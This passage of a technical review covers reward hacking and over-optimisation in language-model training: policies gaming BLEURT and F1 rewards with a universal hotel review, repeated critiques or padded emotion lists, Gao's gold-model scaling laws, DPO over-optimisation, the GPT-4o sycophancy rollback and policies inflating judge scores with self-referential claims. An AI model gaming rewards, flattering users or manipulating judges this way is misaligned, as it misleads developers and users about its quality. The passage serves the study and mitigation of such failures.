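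Training on BLEURT and BERTScore together stopped the model from producing the hotel review, because a text unrelated to the reference gets a poor BERTScore. Combining BLEURT with COMET also stopped it, and raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. The team measured variety by the entropy of the output sentences, which rose from 6.58 with BLEURT alone, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences, to 11.55 with either combination. The maximum for 3,003 sentences is also 11.55, so practically every translation was different. This shows that the repetition stopped, but varied translations can still be wrong.

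Adding some supervised training was another successful remedy:

loss = λ × metric loss + (1 − λ) × supervised loss

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable and the learned metrics improved. The supervised part trains the model to make every word of the reference more probable, so a model that writes about hotels whatever the prompt is penalised.

PrefBERT has the same basic design as BLEURT, but policies trained against it with GRPO still wrote readable answers, so collapse is not inevitable. It may still happen when training on such a scorer for longer or in another language, so it makes sense to check for outputs that recur across prompts.

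### More critiques and more emotion labels

Two studies from 2026 show how a policy can exploit recall and F1 even when these scores compare meaning rather than wording. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, critique them and name the better one. A model rewarded only for its final choice can guess and justify the guess badly, so the team added a reward for critiques that resembled those written by people. Another language model listed the points in both critiques and counted how many matched.

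Before training, the team tested several versions of this score on 49 critiques they had labelled correct or incorrect. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare all the points, they classified 46 critiques correctly with recall, 42 with F1 and 39 with precision. But when they used recall as the training reward, the model learned to write too many critiques, since each extra one might match a point that a person had made. Its reward went up and its benchmark results got worse.

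The team switched to F1 over the core points, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini doing the comparison. In the test on fixed critiques, recall and F1 had each produced 42 correct verdicts in this setting. F1's advantage appeared only once a model was training against the score.

Late in longer training runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became very long and the similarity reward rose, but it chose the better answer less often. The reward probably rose because the comparison counted each repeat as another match. Suppose a person made two points and the model makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the model writes the matching point four more times, five of its eight points match, so precision rises to 5/8 and F1 to 0.56. The team gave the full bonus for any F1 above 0.5, so those four repeats would be enough to earn it.

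To address this, they instructed the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first, much as BLEU limits how many times a repeated word can count as a match. They give no figures for the effect of this check. Their final method also gave the similarity bonus only if the model had chosen the right answer. Across seven benchmarks, a 7B model averaged 61.6% without the bonus, 62.8% with the bonus available even for wrong choices, and 63.4% with the final method. (The paper prints 64.8% for the last figure, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) Similarity was useful here as an addition to a reward that was harder to game.

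*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video, with no fixed list of labels. The reward was the F1 score between the model's labels and human labels, after merging related words such as "happy" and "joyful". The model learned to produce long lists of emotion words. *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) had already reported the same behaviour.

An F1 reward can encourage a model to list extra words. If people chose "happy" and "surprised", the answer "happy" scores 0.67. The answer "happy, joyful, cheerful" also scores 0.67 if the metric merges the three words, so adding synonyms doesn't lower the score. Adding "surprised" would raise the score to 1, while adding a wrong guess would lower it to 0.50. A guess therefore raises the expected score if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

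Lian and colleagues tried three penalties. Each multiplies the reward by a factor when the number of labels the model gives, o, exceeds the number people gave, y.

| Penalty | Factor for y = 3, o = 6 | Test score | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / (o − y + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 | no |
| y / o | 0.50 | 67.79 | no |
| log y / log o | 0.61 | 68.05 | no |
| none | 1 | 68.39 | yes |

All three stopped the long lists and lowered the score by less than one point. The strictest also made the reward get worse during training, so the team recommends the other two, which scored almost the same when averaged over three runs (68.05 and 68.00).

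The test score uses the same metric as the reward but omits the penalty, so the model with the overlong lists scores highest. A developer who looked only at this score would choose that model; someone had to read the answers to notice the problem.

The penalties can also discourage correct labels. Suppose people chose three emotions and the model names three, two of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.67. Adding the missing emotion as a fourth label raises F1 to 0.86, but the factor y / o reduces the reward to 0.64, so the model scores higher by leaving the correct label out. The logarithmic penalty still slightly favours the addition, with a reward of 0.68. But when people chose only one label, this penalty changes from the mildest to the harshest, because log 1 = 0 and any second label reduces the reward to zero.

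Reinforcement learning also did not help on tasks where a simple label is enough. On four sentiment datasets, where the model only has to decide whether the emotion is positive or negative, it scored 0.2 to 1.9 points lower than its predecessor without reinforcement learning. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's tendency to add unnecessary subtle emotion words.

### When higher similarity brings no better content

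A similarity reward can fail even if the policy finds no way to exploit it. In the text-reconstruction experiment in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, for example, DPO on pairs chosen by BERTScore brought no improvement. The table shows the results of one round of DPO with different ways of choosing the better reconstruction. A judge model scored how much of the gist and detail survived. Repetition is the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word runs were repeats.

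| Basis for choosing pairs | BERTScore F1 | Gist | Detail | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.8% |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 | 0.0% |
| Judged gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 | 3.1% |
| Judged detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 1.5% |

Training on BERTScore didn't raise BERTScore, so this is not reward hacking. The chosen and rejected reconstructions apparently didn't differ in a way the model could learn from. The judged rewards increased gist by up to 43% and detail by up to 26%, but a developer who selected the final model by BERTScore would have discarded the better models.

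The same judge supplied the judged rewards and scored these results, which gives those rewards an advantage. The gains are so large that this advantage is unlikely to explain all of them, but using a different judge for scoring would have made the comparison fairer.

The researchers also tried a narrower similarity measure, the F1 of proper names and numbers. If the source contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024" and the reconstruction contains "Alice" and "London", the score is 0.40. The measure targets wrong names and dates, which barely affect BERTScore. Training on this measure alone raised it from 0.232 to 0.242 and left gist and detail almost unchanged. The measure could not have detected the false statement about the drug either, because that sentence contains no names or numbers.

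The name-and-number score was more useful in a mixture. Training on judged gist and detail had lowered it to 0.211. Giving it 30% of the weight brought it back to 0.228, while gist and detail each fell by less than 0.015. At a weight of 70%, gist fell further, from 0.341 to 0.311. A combined reward lets a developer choose a compromise between these qualities, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

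The mixed reward failed to protect qualities that its components did not measure. For example, no component specifically measured whether the model conveyed a patient's sex correctly. On sentences about patients, a kind of text the model had not trained on, its accuracy on this detail fell from 96% before DPO to 70% after four rounds. A question-answering model with no information about the patient also got 70%. In the main experiments, repetition also became much more common, affecting 28% of outputs from the same kind of model.

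### Drift towards the reference

The hotel review and the long lists of emotions are cases of gaming, where the policy exploits a weakness in how the metric compares texts. Better reference answers would not have prevented them. In drift, the metric works as intended and the policy becomes more like the reference answers, but those answers are not what people want. A perfect measure of similarity would make drift faster because it would move the policy towards those answers more efficiently.

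A policy that reproduced every human-written reference summary exactly would get a perfect ROUGE score, but people would prefer its summaries to the references only half the time, because the two would be identical. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3B policy trained with human feedback to the references 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, trained to imitate the references, the figure was 43%.

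On a scale from 1 to 7, labellers gave the top rating to 23% of the references and 45% of the summaries from a 6.7B policy trained with human feedback. Some of this advantage came from the trained policies writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, labellers still preferred the 6.7B policy's summaries to the references about 65% of the time. Even a reward that measured similarity to the references perfectly would have trained these models to write summaries that people liked less than those a policy could learn to write from a reward model.

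The refusals that RefAlign's policy learned from its teacher are also drift, at least for users who wanted an answer. In the PrefBERT comparison, the decline of chat models trained to overlap with Reddit answers is probably drift too. Human critiques can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues warn that the critiques in their dataset may not suit groups with other regional or cultural preferences. A model that matched those critiques perfectly would still reflect the standards of the people who wrote them.

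Gaming and drift can look the same, since in both cases the reward rises while people become less satisfied. Comparing the outputs with their references helps show which is happening. If people like the references but dislike outputs that score just as well, the problem is the metric. If the outputs do resemble the references and people dislike both, the developer needs different references.

A remedy for gaming can make drift worse. Mixing in supervised training stopped the universal translations by tying the model more closely to the reference text, but with poor references it would also teach the model their faults more thoroughly. Replacing recall with F1 discourages padding, but it also penalises correct and useful points that the reference omits. Length penalties based on the reference carry over its author's idea of how long an answer should be. Using several references can reduce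 drift if their authors have different habits, but a reward based on five answers from models that all hedge in the same way will still favour hedging.

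## How learned reward models are over-optimised

A reward model can give its highest score to an answer that is better than any reference, so a policy trained on it doesn't have to reproduce the references' faults. But the model's scores are estimates from a limited number of preference pairs, and a policy trained against them for long enough learns to produce answers that the model overrates. Detecting this requires scoring the same answers with both the reward model and a more reliable measure that is never used in training.

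People could supply the second score, but plotting a smooth curve takes a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model instead of people. Researchers were still using this method in September 2026.

### A gold model in place of people

The "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher in each pair as preferred. The team trained proxies, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, with best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting model.

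The KL divergence measures that movement. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm in the KL penalty. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. KL behaves like a squared distance, so the team plotted the gold score against its square root, d. Two formulas fitted the results:

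best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The starting model's average score is 0, and the unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. Each method has its own a, which sets how fast the score rises, and b, which sets how strongly the curve bends down.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope, a − 2bd, reaches zero at d = a/2b, where the score is a²/4b. (One caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With a = 1 and b = 0.25, values picked for easy arithmetic, the peak is a score of 1 at d = 2:

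| n | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, 16 samples achieve 90% of the best possible gain, and samples beyond 147 use more compute and make the chosen answer worse. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million samples.

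For reinforcement learning, the score peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and its value there is b × d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds at the start of training.

The team chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the outcome. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to results they had already seen.

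### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both follow a bell curve with an average of 0. Then

expected gold score = proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1. The expected gold score rises half as much as the proxy score, so pushing the proxy higher would still help.

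The gold score falls only if the proxy becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers in the training pairs. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in those pairs, the proxy learns to reward length, even when extra length no longer helps. They believe such errors account for most of b, though they did not test this separately.

One prompt from the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From three answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked one about a pipe that has trouble staying full, which had a gold score of −0.02. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold score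 on a single prompt therefore rises and falls as the number of answers grows, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, the answer most people would call right. Gold scores are a substitute for human judgement and have their own errors. The gold model and the proxies are all GPT-3 models, so they may share some of those errors. If they do, the curves understate how badly a policy can go wrong.

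### Model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger d. In reinforcement learning, every proxy size could be fitted with the same value of a. If a stays at 1 and b drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a score of 1.36 at d = 2.7 to 1.79 at d = 4.5.

More preference pairs helped too, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size were barely better than random guessing, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 pairs and 0.684 after four passes over the same pairs, while one pass over 8,000 different pairs brought it down to 0.655. Repeating pairs is therefore no substitute for buying new ones. At $0.67 each, 2,000 pairs cost $1,340. The threshold may well be higher for human labels, since the gold model's labels never contradicted each other.

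Policy size made little difference to over-optimisation. A 6B policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2B policy and gained less, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL.

The KL penalty is the usual protection against over-optimisation, but in these experiments it did not raise the gold score at any given KL. It made the policy stop moving earlier, so a developer could have had the same benefit by ending the run sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

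Fresh labels offer a way to push the peak further out. If a developer splits the journey into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on new pairs at each stage, the formula predicts an extra gold score of

b × d × log k

With b = 0.5 and d = 2.7, two stages would add 0.94 to the earlier peak of 1.36. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same for every new reward model and that the distances add. The team did not run this experiment. A developer who has to divide a fixed labelling budget between the stages would train weaker reward models and probably gain less.

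### How far a policy can move on a given number of pairs

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They ask how large a KL budget a developer should allow when the reward model was trained on M preference pairs.

Their theory reduces training to choosing one answer from a pool. Each answer has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the pool is relevant to any one prompt. If K is the KL budget, then the average gain over the starting model can't exceed

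σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the braces is a limit on movement. A policy that stays close to the starting model can't concentrate on the few best answers, even if those answers are known. The second is a limit on information. M pairs contain at most 2M different answers, so they can at most identify the best of those. The lower limit determines the gain. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the labels contain no further information for the policy to use, and extra movement only adds risk.

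If p = 0.1, the information limit is 7.6 with 10,000 pairs and 9.9 with 100,000. At the human price above, the larger set costs $67,000 instead of $6,700. It raises the useful KL budget by 2.3 and the highest possible gain by 14%, from 3.9σ to 4.5σ.

A developer can't count on reaching that limit. To show what is achievable, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that compares every answer in a small set with every other one. M pairs are enough to rank about √(2M) answers completely, which is 141 answers for 10,000 pairs and 447 for 100,000. The corresponding KL budgets are log(p√(2M)), or 2.6 and 3.8, so collecting ten times as many pairs raises the budget by only 1.15. Because these budgets are far below the information limits and p is unknown in practice, the theory is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting an initial one. If a developer's tests show that quality peaks at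 a KL of 4 with 10,000 pairs, 100,000 similar pairs should support a KL of roughly 5.2 to 6.3. In best-of-n sampling, that is 3 to 10 times as many samples.

A KL budget chosen for best-of-n does not carry over to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. They attribute this to best-of-n searching close to the starting model, whereas each PPO step changes the policy that the previous step produced.

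The theory also explains why the gain has a ceiling, but not why true reward falls with further optimisation. Its ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the labels, and maximising that score never lowers the expected true reward. This is not guaranteed for a trained reward model. The proof also assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, whereas in practice a reward model is useful because what it learns from one answer also applies to similar ones.

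To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model and trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 pairs. Each proxy picked the best of N answers to each of 128 new prompts, from a pool of 8,192 answers per prompt. They then recorded the highest average gold score across all values of N. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. These results support diminishing returns on this scale well, but the exact form is less certain because a curve in log M explained 99.0%.

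The 97 to 99% fit reported in the abstract covers only the runs without noise in the gold model's labels. When the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fit was 95 to 96%.

The advice on KL budgets depends on where the peak occurs, but these fits cover only its height, so the advice still rests mainly on the theory. The team added pairs by adding prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt, so some of the gain may have come from the greater variety of prompts. They used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted answers the starting model had already written rather than training a policy.

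Buying more preference pairs is a slow way to make a reward model safer to optimise. A developer with a fixed budget may do better to spend the money on measuring quality during training and stopping when it is near its peak.

### The same rise and fall in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, that apply different losses to the same preference pairs. They used seven values of the penalty strength β to produce policies at different distances from the starting model. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset, and the policies' win rate replaced the gold score.

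With all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a parabola in d fitted them about equally well. With a weak penalty, most policies performed best only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1B model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO hardly over-optimised.

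A policy trained with DPO implies a reward for each answer, and one can check how often that reward ranks a pair correctly. Among policies of the same size, neither this accuracy nor the DPO loss had a visible relation to the win rate. To detect over-optimisation, a developer therefore has to save copies of the policy during the first pass through the training data and compare their outputs. The win rate still rose and then fell after a correction for length, so the policies were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

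Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to answers that appear in no preference pair. The DPO loss can reach its minimum while most of the probability moves to such an answer, as in Zeng and colleagues' toy case. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three methods shifted substantial probability to answers outside the data. DPO avoids training a reward model, but its policies still need the same checks.

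### When a pair of rewards is hackable

Skalse's definition of an unhackable proxy, in which a higher proxy reward never means a lower true reward, has a precise counterpart for language models. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, write J(π) for the average proxy reward of policy π over prompts and answers, and J*(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable if the set of possible policies contains a π and a π′ such that

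J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′)

In other words, the proxy reward ranks two policies in the wrong order.

The earlier example of the drug for young children gives such a pair for a similarity reward. Moving from a policy that writes the true paraphrase to one that falsely writes that the drug is not safe raises J from 0.23 to 0.59 under smoothed BLEU. If the true reward is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, the same change lowers J* from 1 to 0.

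Gao's riddle shows the same kind of reversal for a learned reward model, with the gold score as the true reward. A policy that answers "A sponge" has a J of 0.23 and a J* of 0.48, while one that describes the tornado has a J of 0.90 and a J* of −0.34.

Both kinds of reward are therefore hackable, as is nearly every proxy under this definition. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues also covers any set of policies that includes all small variations on some policy. In such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, or if the two rank all policies identically. The policies within a fixed KL divergence of a starting model form such a set, so a KL limit can reduce the damage but can't make an imperfect proxy unhackable.

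More proxies can be unhackable when the list of policies is finite. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. A proxy that rewards two of the rooms is unhackable, because a higher proxy score never goes with fewer clean rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. As a rule of thumb, a proxy can omit details if together they matter less than any single detail it includes. By this rule, PARED's lack of a feature for tone would be harmless only if tone mattered very little.

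*Correlated Proxies* objects that the definition is too restrictive. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states its alternative formally, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if

J*(the policy with the highest proxy reward) < J*(base policy)

In the best-of-n example with a = 1 and b = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2 and falls back to the starting model's level at d = 4. A policy between those points is over-optimised but still better than the starting model. A developer would want to stop optimising well before d = 4.

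### Similarity rewards on the same curve

Both kinds of reward can fail, so the choice between them depends on how soon and how badly each one fails. The scaling-law studies by Gao, Rafailov, Aouad and their colleagues don't provide this comparison, because none includes a similarity reward.

The best-of-N comparison in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* comes closest. It used human labellers instead of a gold model, and ROUGE did worse than the reward models. However, it covers one task and older models, and doesn't include reinforcement learning. BLEUBERI trained policies with both kinds of reward, but its published scores are for finished policies and don't show how quality changed during training.

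The missing comparison could be run on data like that of Aouad and colleagues, who already have gold scores for 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. Someone would need to add a reference answer for each prompt and use BLEU to pick the best of N answers. SacreBLEU would take about 14 minutes to score all 1.05 million answers, and generating 128 references with GPT-4o would cost about 30 cents. The gold model would unfairly favour proxies trained on its labels, so people should judge at least a sample of the chosen answers.

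### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

Gao and colleagues' curves measure the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but not any gap between those labels and what people want on reflection. This second gap became visible in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version's sycophancy included flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Three days later the company began to restore the previous version.

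The update had added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so this signal probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter, earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. These accounts don't show how much the thumbs data contributed.

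An added reward can displace the main one in controlled experiments too. Li and colleagues rewarded a 4B model for correct maths answers and also for short ones. When they added the two rewards together, the model solved only 22% of problems within four attempts. It solved 58% when brevity earned credit only in correct answers. The model had learned to write brief guesses because short answers are easier to produce than correct ones. Agreeing with a user may similarly be easier than helping them, but the experiment covers only maths and can't confirm that this happened to GPT-4o.

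OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and none of those it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because a small group of users had tried it and liked it. That trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just started using as a reward. An independent gold score is supposed to prevent the error this can cause: if users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their feedback produces more flattery, which then looks like an improvement in the trial.

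Flattery itself would not have raised a similarity reward based on level-headed reference answers. If the reward measured only ROUGE-L recall, though, flattery would not have lowered it either, because recall does not penalise padding.

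## Giving the reference answer to a judge model

A judge model with a reference answer in its prompt can recognise a paraphrase, unlike BLEU, and can check a date or a dose against that answer, unlike a reward model. Shi et al. measured how much the reference helps, first by comparing judges' choices with people's and then by training policies on the judges' choices.

### How the judge uses the reference

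The judge receives an instruction, two candidate outputs and a reference, and picks the better output. The main prompt, RefEval, describes the reference as a correct and successful answer. It tells the judge to check the candidates' facts against the reference, consider how closely each candidate matches it, and mark down material that goes beyond it. A second prompt, RefMatch, tells the judge to pick the candidate more similar to the reference, but not to count shared words if a candidate fails to follow the instruction. For comparison, the team wrote a Ref-Free prompt with much the same advice and no reference.

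The test used 1,385 human-labelled pairs from five datasets. GPT-4o wrote the references, and 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters each judged every pair in both orders. Accuracy is the share of choices that match the human label.

| Prompt | Reference included | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompt (LLMBar) | no | 72.3% |
| Earlier prompt (LLMBar) | yes | 74.0% |
| Ref-Free | no | 73.7% |
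| RefMatch | yes | 77.7% |
| RefEval | yes | 79.1% |

With the earlier prompt, which gave little guidance on using the reference, accuracy rose by only 1.7 points. Shi et al. report that RefEval gains 6.8 points over the earlier prompt, but its 5.4-point gain over Ref-Free is a better estimate of the reference's own contribution.

The reference added 7.1 points on pairs whose worse output had been made to look attractive, for example with an engaging tone. On MT-Bench, however, RefEval scored 76.7%, almost the same as the 76.5% that another earlier prompt scored without a reference.

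Weak judges gained much more than strong ones:

| Judge | Ref-Free | RefEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 63.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 87.6% |

With a reference, the 9B Gemma model judged as accurately as the 70B Llama model. Qwen2.5 14B became slightly less accurate, despite the claim in the paper's appendix that every open model improved significantly. GPT-4o used references it had written itself, so they could give it little new information.

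The quality of the reference also matters. When Tulu 2 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the references, the 70B Llama judge scored 83.4% on four of the datasets, compared with 83.2% with no reference. A 7B Qwen judge still gained 2.1 points from the same references.

The evidence on human references is weaker than the abstract suggests, because nobody wrote any from scratch for the test. One of the paper's authors revised 23 of GPT-4o's references for the 319 adversarial pairs, without seeing the candidates or the labels. RefEval's accuracy then rose by 1.6 to 1.9 points for each of four judges, two of them frontier models at the time. With GPT-4o as the judge, it rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about five pairs. GPT-4o had judged all 23 pairs wrongly before, so its score on them had little room to fall. In another table, GPT-4o scores 88.9% on this dataset with its own unedited references, which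 is higher than its score with the edited ones.

### Training on the judge's choices

Shi et al. then used RefEval to train two policies, the chat version of Llama 3 8B and a Qwen2.5 7B base model that they had first put through SFT on the Tulu 3 data. The procedure had four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the policy learned to imitate them through SFT.
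2. The resulting model wrote five answers to each prompt.
3. The same model, now acting as the judge with the reference in its prompt, compared all ten pairs of answers. The answer with the best average result became the preferred one, and the answer with the worst became the rejected one.
4. The policy trained on these pairs with DPO.

The methods in this section use reference answers to produce preference pairs, not to replace them. The first number in each table cell is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, and the second is the score on Arena-Hard.

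| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 / 27.1 | 14.4 / 23.4 |
| DPO with ArmoRM labels | 49.2 / 40.4 | 32.6 / 58.6 |
| SFT on the references | 53.9 / 42.2 | 48.8 / 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with ROUGE labels | 56.4 / 52.1 | 50.9 / 67.4 |
| SFT, then DPO with BERTScore labels | 58.8 / 53.0 | 55.3 / 64.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with own labels, no reference | 67.5 / 53.8 | 65.1 / 71.8 |
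| SFT, then DPO with own labels and reference | 73.1 / 58.7 | 70.0 / 74.1 |
| SFT, then DPO with ArmoRM labels | 73.9 / 58.6 | 66.8 / 72.2 |

SFT alone beat DPO with the ArmoRM reward model in three of the four comparisons. This reflects the teacher's strength more than the merits of the methods, because the SFT policy imitated DeepSeek-V3, which scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval, while the DPO policy learned only from its own answers.

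When both methods started from the SFT model, labels from the reference-guided judge worked about as well as ArmoRM's on Llama and somewhat better on Qwen. The Qwen result is more interesting for a developer without preference data because the Qwen judge had only had SFT, while Llama's chat version had already gone through Meta's full post-training.

Most of the improvement from DPO came without the reference. On AlpacaEval, the Llama policy gained 13.6 points from judging its own answers without a reference, and using the reference added another 5.6. Across both policies and benchmarks, the reference added 2.3 to 5.6 points, with the clearest benefit in coding and maths.

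The BERTScore row can be compared directly with the reference-guided judge, since both use the reference and only the labelling method differed. The reference-guided judge beat BERTScore by more than 14 points on AlpacaEval for both policies, and by 5.7 and 9.6 points on Arena-Hard. Even the judge without a reference beat BERTScore in all four comparisons, though only by 0.8 points on Arena-Hard with Llama. So in this setting, measuring similarity left much of the useful information in the references unused.

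GPT-4 models judged both benchmarks, and the study has no human evaluation of the trained policies. Each result is also the best from a search over several values of β.

### Why imitation worked better than in RefAlign

In the RefAlign experiments, SFT on references from Llama 3.3 70B raised Mistral's AlpacaEval score by only 3.9 points. In Shi et al.'s experiments, SFT on references from DeepSeek-V3 raised Llama's score by 28.9 points. The policies and training recipes differ, but another run by Shi et al. suggests that the teacher explains most of the difference. When GPT-4o mini wrote the references, SFT raised the same Llama model's score by only 3.7 points, to 28.7.

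On Arena-Hard, though, the two teachers led to similar scores, 40.7 with GPT-4o mini and 42.2 with DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek-V3's answers were simply better, they should have helped on both benchmarks. AlpacaEval has more open-ended requests, so part of the large gain there may come from a DeepSeek-V3 style that the benchmark's judge scores highly. Human raters would have to compare the two SFT policies to settle this.

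The choice of teacher had a similar effect after DPO. With GPT-4o mini's references, the policy trained on reference-guided labels scored 58.3 on Arena-Hard, almost the same as with DeepSeek-V3's, but only 44.4 on AlpacaEval. A developer who sees a large gain from imitation should therefore check it on more than one benchmark before crediting the method.

### From a reference to a rubric

A judge can also work from a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. For each criterion j, the judge decides whether the answer meets it (gⱼ = 1) or not (gⱼ = 0). In the version that Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, use, criteria have weights wⱼ, which are negative for mistakes, and

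reward = Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ / (sum of the positive weights)

For a question about headache tablets, a rubric might give 5 points for the maximum daily dose, 3 for advice to see a doctor if the pain lasts, and −4 for recommending a double dose. An answer that gives the maximum dose, omits the advice to see a doctor and recommends a double dose scores (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) gave this family of methods its name. In the basic version, the judge reads the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric and returns one score between 0 and 1. Experts can write the criteria, or a language model can derive them from a reference answer. When no reference exists, *Compute as Teacher* (2026) has the model combine its own answers into a substitute and derive a rubric from it. A judge then counts how many criteria each new answer meets.

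With a rubric, the policy doesn't have to match the reference's wording or order. The developer can also remove the reference's faults, such as an unnecessary refusal, before they affect training. But the policy gets no reward for qualities the rubric omits, just as PARED's reward doesn't reflect anything its features leave out.

Writing a separate rubric for every prompt could cost as much as writing references, but a general one may be enough. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model on health questions from HealthBench, whose prompts come with their own rubrics. Training with those rubrics improved the model's score by 13.5%. Training with 13 general criteria, such as factual correctness and recognising an emergency, improved it by 8.3% when all the criteria applied from the start. The team's own method, which introduces the same criteria gradually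 and compares answers in pairs, improved it by 14.6%.

### How policies game a judge

Statements in an answer about the answer itself can raise the score a judge model gives it. Wang and colleagues trained policies on science questions, with Qwen3 32B as the judge. In one recipe, they first used SFT on answers written by a larger model that had the rubric in its prompt, then GRPO on the rubric reward. After 600 GRPO steps, a phrase search for such statements flagged 75.2% of this policy's answers.

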